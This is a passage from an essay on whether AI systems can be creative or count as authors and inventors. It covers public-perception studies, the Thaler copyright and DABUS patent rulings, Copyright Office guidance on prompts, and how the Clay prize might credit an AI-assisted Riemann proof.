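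The rise in uses of the phrase "creative AI" shows that people talk about it more than they used to, but not what they think of it. The phrase can occur in a sentence denying that creative AI exists, or it may just mean AI for designers and musicians, as "creative software" does. Somebody would have to read a sample of the passages to find out what people think. Both counts also stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they miss nearly everything written since people began using such systems.

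In July 2021, Caterina Moruzzi surveyed 161 people, giving them short descriptions of how a picture was painted and a vaccine was discovered. The work was done by a human, an AI system or a team of both. Moruzzi (2023) reports in *Creative Agents* that people rated the AI systems as significantly less creative than humans who did the same task, and as having less agency. The more agency they saw in the maker, the more creative they found it and the more willing they were to call it the author. When a human and an AI system worked together, most called the system a "tool".

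Defenders of the agency condition would expect this correlation. But people would give the same answers if they took agency only as a sign of ability, or if they rated a maker highly on everything because it impressed them in one way. Pearson and colleagues add that the survey doesn't show that people decide about agency first. Moruzzi herself thinks the results might be different now that so many people have talked to chatbots.

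An experiment can change one thing about the maker and keep the rest the same. In 2022, Elzė Sigutė Mikalonytė and Markus Kneer tested 693 people in two such experiments. The painter in their story was either a human or a robot run by AI, and made the painting either on purpose or by accident. People were about as willing to call the robot's painting art as the human's, but much less willing to call the robot an artist, partly because they were less inclined to think it had artistic intentions.

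So people seem to judge products and makers by different standards, with intention mattering more for makers. This partly supports Gaut, whose theory is about makers. But "artist" is also an occupation, so someone might call a robot creative but not an artist.

In other experiments, researchers show everyone the same work and change only the label. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans reported 16 such experiments in 2025, with more than 27,000 participants. People rated creative writing about 6% lower on average when they believed AI had produced it. The researchers tried many ways of removing this penalty, and hardly any worked.

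That is a small drop. If people thought that only humans could write creatively, the label would probably lower ratings far more. But readers who rate a story are mostly judging the story itself, so they could rate it highly and still deny that its maker was creative.

Guglielmo Magni and colleagues asked about creativity specifically in four experiments with 2,039 people, published in 2024. Participants sometimes rated a product as less creative if they thought AI had made it. They consistently thought that the AI had put in less effort, and this explained the lower ratings. Perhaps people who seem to care about a creator's intentions are partly responding to how hard the creator worked.

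These studies can show which facts about a maker influence people's judgements, but not whether those judgements are correct. People might overlook a requirement they would accept on reflection, or assume that a system meets it. At least for consciousness, there is some evidence that people don't assume this. Pearson and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues in which most Americans didn't believe that AI is conscious. Asking the same people whether a system is creative and whether it is conscious would be a better test.

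The results do weaken arguments that rely on what sounds right. Most people would still agree with Stokes and Paul that a sunset can't be creative, but we can no longer expect as many to agree that "creative AI" is nonsense.

### Copyright without a human author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to get machines legally recognized as creators. He applied to register the copyright in a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", listing his system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as its owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal.

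Judge Patricia Millett wrote in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer requires a signature. The Act also mentions the intentions of joint authors, and Millett remarked that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". She gave no argument for this, and her conclusion didn't depend on it. She said explicitly that the Act as a whole requires a human author, and that no single provision sets a necessary condition for authorship.

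Mondaq's *Supreme Court Denies Cert In AI Authorship Case* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, so the ruling stands. The ruling settles who can hold a right, but not whether the Creativity Machine created the picture. If anything, the officials assumed that it did. They refused registration because they accepted Thaler's statement that the machine had produced the picture with no creative contribution from a person.

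The legal author of a work need not be the person who made it. When employees draw a cartoon as part of their job, the Act treats the employer as the author, even if the employer is a company. Makers also haven't always owned the copyright in their work. Millett notes that married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that qualified for copyright, but the law forbade them to own it.

The court didn't consider Thaler's argument that he was the author himself, because he raised it too late. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, because people can name whoever made or used the AI system as the author. That may not work for people who only write prompts. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be the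 author of the result.

The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes an example from the US Copyright Office. The prompt described a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe. The system supplied the cat's breed, colour, pose and expression, and added a human hand that the prompt had not mentioned.

The Office compares the user to somebody who commissions an artist. The comparison has a precedent in a dispute between a charity and a sculptor that reached the Supreme Court in 1989. According to Mondaq, the appeals court had earlier made clear that commissioning the sculpture and giving detailed directions weren't enough to make the charity an author, because directions are only ideas. The sculptor had a claim to the copyright, but if a language model takes the sculptor's place, nobody does.

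Some people suggested that an unpredictable result needn't rule out authorship, since Jackson Pollock couldn't predict exactly where his paint would land. The Office answered that authorship depends on how much control the human has, not on how predictable the outcome is. That seems right, and it is also a reason not to give foresight much weight in the philosophical debate.

The Office is less convincing when it describes repeatedly revising prompts as "re-rolling the dice". A photographer who takes hundreds of pictures of the same face, changing the light after each one, learns from every attempt, so her results don't depend only on chance. Mondaq also criticizes the Office for not fully explaining why very detailed prompts and extensive refinement should count for so little. Jason Allen, who used more than 600 prompts to refine one image, has sued over the Office's refusal to register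 it. His case was still pending when the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's.

The Office does protect what people visibly contribute. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an AI system a drawing of a mask with roses. The copyright covers the parts of her drawing that are still visible in the finished image, but not the realistic shading that the system added.

### Patents for DABUS

Thaler also applied for patents in many countries on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named an AI system called DABUS as the only inventor and said he hadn't invented either.

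An American appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under the Patent Act. It said it was interpreting a statute and did not need to consider metaphysical questions about the nature of invention. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023. South Africa, which examines applications less thoroughly, had granted a patent in 2021 that named the AI system DABUS as the inventor. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court allowed an application that named DABUS's developer, Stephen Thaler, as the inventor and stated that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention.

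The patent offices' decisions on DABUS are about who may be named as inventor on an application. The offices decided differently even though DABUS had done the same thing in each case, so their decisions can't all be judgments about whether it invented the container.

American patent law comes closer to the philosophical question than copyright law does. As Mondaq's *The Final Word?* explains, its test is "conception", which courts understand as forming a definite idea of the complete invention in one's mind. The US patent office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as something like a laboratory instrument. That comparison fits a chemist who uses a model to check her own idea. But if the model produced the complete idea and no human did, nobody conceived the invention in the legal sense, and nobody can patent it, even if it works well.

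### A million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports mathematical research, offers $1 million for solving each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the institute hasn't decided what to do about the Riemann proof. The Week quotes him as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

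The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows the prize to go to "one person" or to several solvers or their heirs. That seems to exclude Claude but doesn't obviously exclude Alpöge. The rules don't forbid any method of working or require the winner to understand the solution. They do require publication, normally in a refereed mathematical journal, followed by at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge released computer code and a short note, so even if a journal published the proof tomorrow, he couldn't receive the money before the end of 2028.

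The Institute also has to consider whether a solution depends crucially on previously published insights, and it may give a share of the prize to the people who published them. This could matter a great deal for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI has said that it won't claim the prize, while Buckmaster credits much of his progress to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and thinks that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

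The difficulty in assigning credit for the Riemann proof is mostly in deciding what the prize is for. If it is for bringing about a correct solution, Alpöge has an excellent claim, since he chose the strategy and the proof exists because of him. If it is for having the ideas, he would have to share the credit with Claude, which can't accept it. Strogatz suggested that Claude was the horse and Alpöge the jockey. By the custom of racing, most of the prize money would then go to the horse's owner, Anthropic.

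The rules allow the Institute to withhold a prize if it can't decide how to attribute a solution. It could withhold the prize here, and mathematicians would still have the proof.
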